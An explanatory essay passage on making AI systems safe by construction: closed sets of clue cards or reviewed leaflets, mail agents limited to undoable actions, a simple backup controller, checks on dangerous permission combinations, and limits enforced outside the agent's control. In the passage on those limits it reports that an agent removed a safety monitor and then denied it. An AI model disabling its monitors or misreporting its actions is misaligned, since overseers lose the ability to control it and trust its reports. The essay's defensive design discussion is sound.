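A game designer could reply that "solvable" has an exact meaning largely because designers made sure it did. They gave each key its own lock, removed unlimited loops from a scripting language, or gave the player ropes and bombs, so that the property was easy to check or hard to violate.

The same approach works for the detective game. The designer can prepare 40 clue cards and record which suspects each one clears, and the model then chooses the card that best fits the conversation instead of writing freely. The program keeps a list of the remaining suspects and rejects any card that would leave fewer than two. There are only 2⁶ = 64 possible lists, so a programmer can check every case. If players can talk to each other, they need to share one list. The guarantee is exact as long as the cards are correct, but the suspects can no longer say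 anything that is not on a card.

For medical advice, a developer could limit the model to showing leaflets that a pharmacist has reviewed or referring the user to a person. Because the list is closed, every text can be reviewed in advance, but the model may still choose the wrong leaflet. A leaflet that is right for most adults may also harm a reader with weak kidneys if the system doesn't account for that condition.

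### Agents whose actions someone can undo

Software agents are a promising case because a developer controls what they can do, even without being able to predict what they will try. Consider an assistant that manages someone's mail and documents:

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Move a message to the bin | Move it back | The owner may have missed a deadline |
| Edit a shared document | Restore the earlier version | A colleague may have acted on the wrong figures |
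| Pay an invoice | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse |
| Send a message | Impossible once someone has read it | The recipient knows what it said |

If the assistant is permitted only the first two actions, and the system keeps old versions where the assistant can't delete them, the owner can restore every file from any state the assistant can produce. This guarantee resembles Cooper and Bazzaz's requirement that a player can never get stuck. A programmer can establish it by checking the short list of permitted actions, without proving anything about the language model.

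*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related design from control engineering, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. The verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always behave safely. For the mail assistant, the simple controller could stop the agent and restore last night's copy. Simply switching off a controller is not always safe, however. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a car on the road needs a backup that can bring it to a halt safely.

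Permissions also have to be safe in combination. An agent that can both read confidential files and write to strangers can leak those files, although neither permission alone would let it. With 20 permissions there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A program can check them all, but only against combinations that somebody has identified as dangerous.

The limits on an agent must be outside its control. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent may break a written instruction not to touch the monitor. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision of the Model Spec also made controlling side effects a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. If the operating system blocks the agent's access to the monitor, the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

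Verification suits such barriers because the code that enforces them can be small and has an exact purpose. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One component was the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. The effort of writing proofs used to grow too fast for large systems. ARIA hopes AI will solve this problem, and its eight projects include work on containing AI agents. The proofs still hold only if the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

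Tight limits also make an agent less useful. Many people want an assistant precisely so that it can send messages or pay invoices. The commenter who raised human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks that can be formally verified. A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If the system holds each outgoing message for an hour, the owner has time to cancel it, but an owner who catches nine out of ten mistakes will still let one through.

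Permissions also do not control what the agent tells its owner. An assistant that can only write drafts may misstate the terms of a contract in one of them. No rule about files or payments would prevent this, and whether the mistake does harm depends on how carefully the owner reads the draft before sending it.
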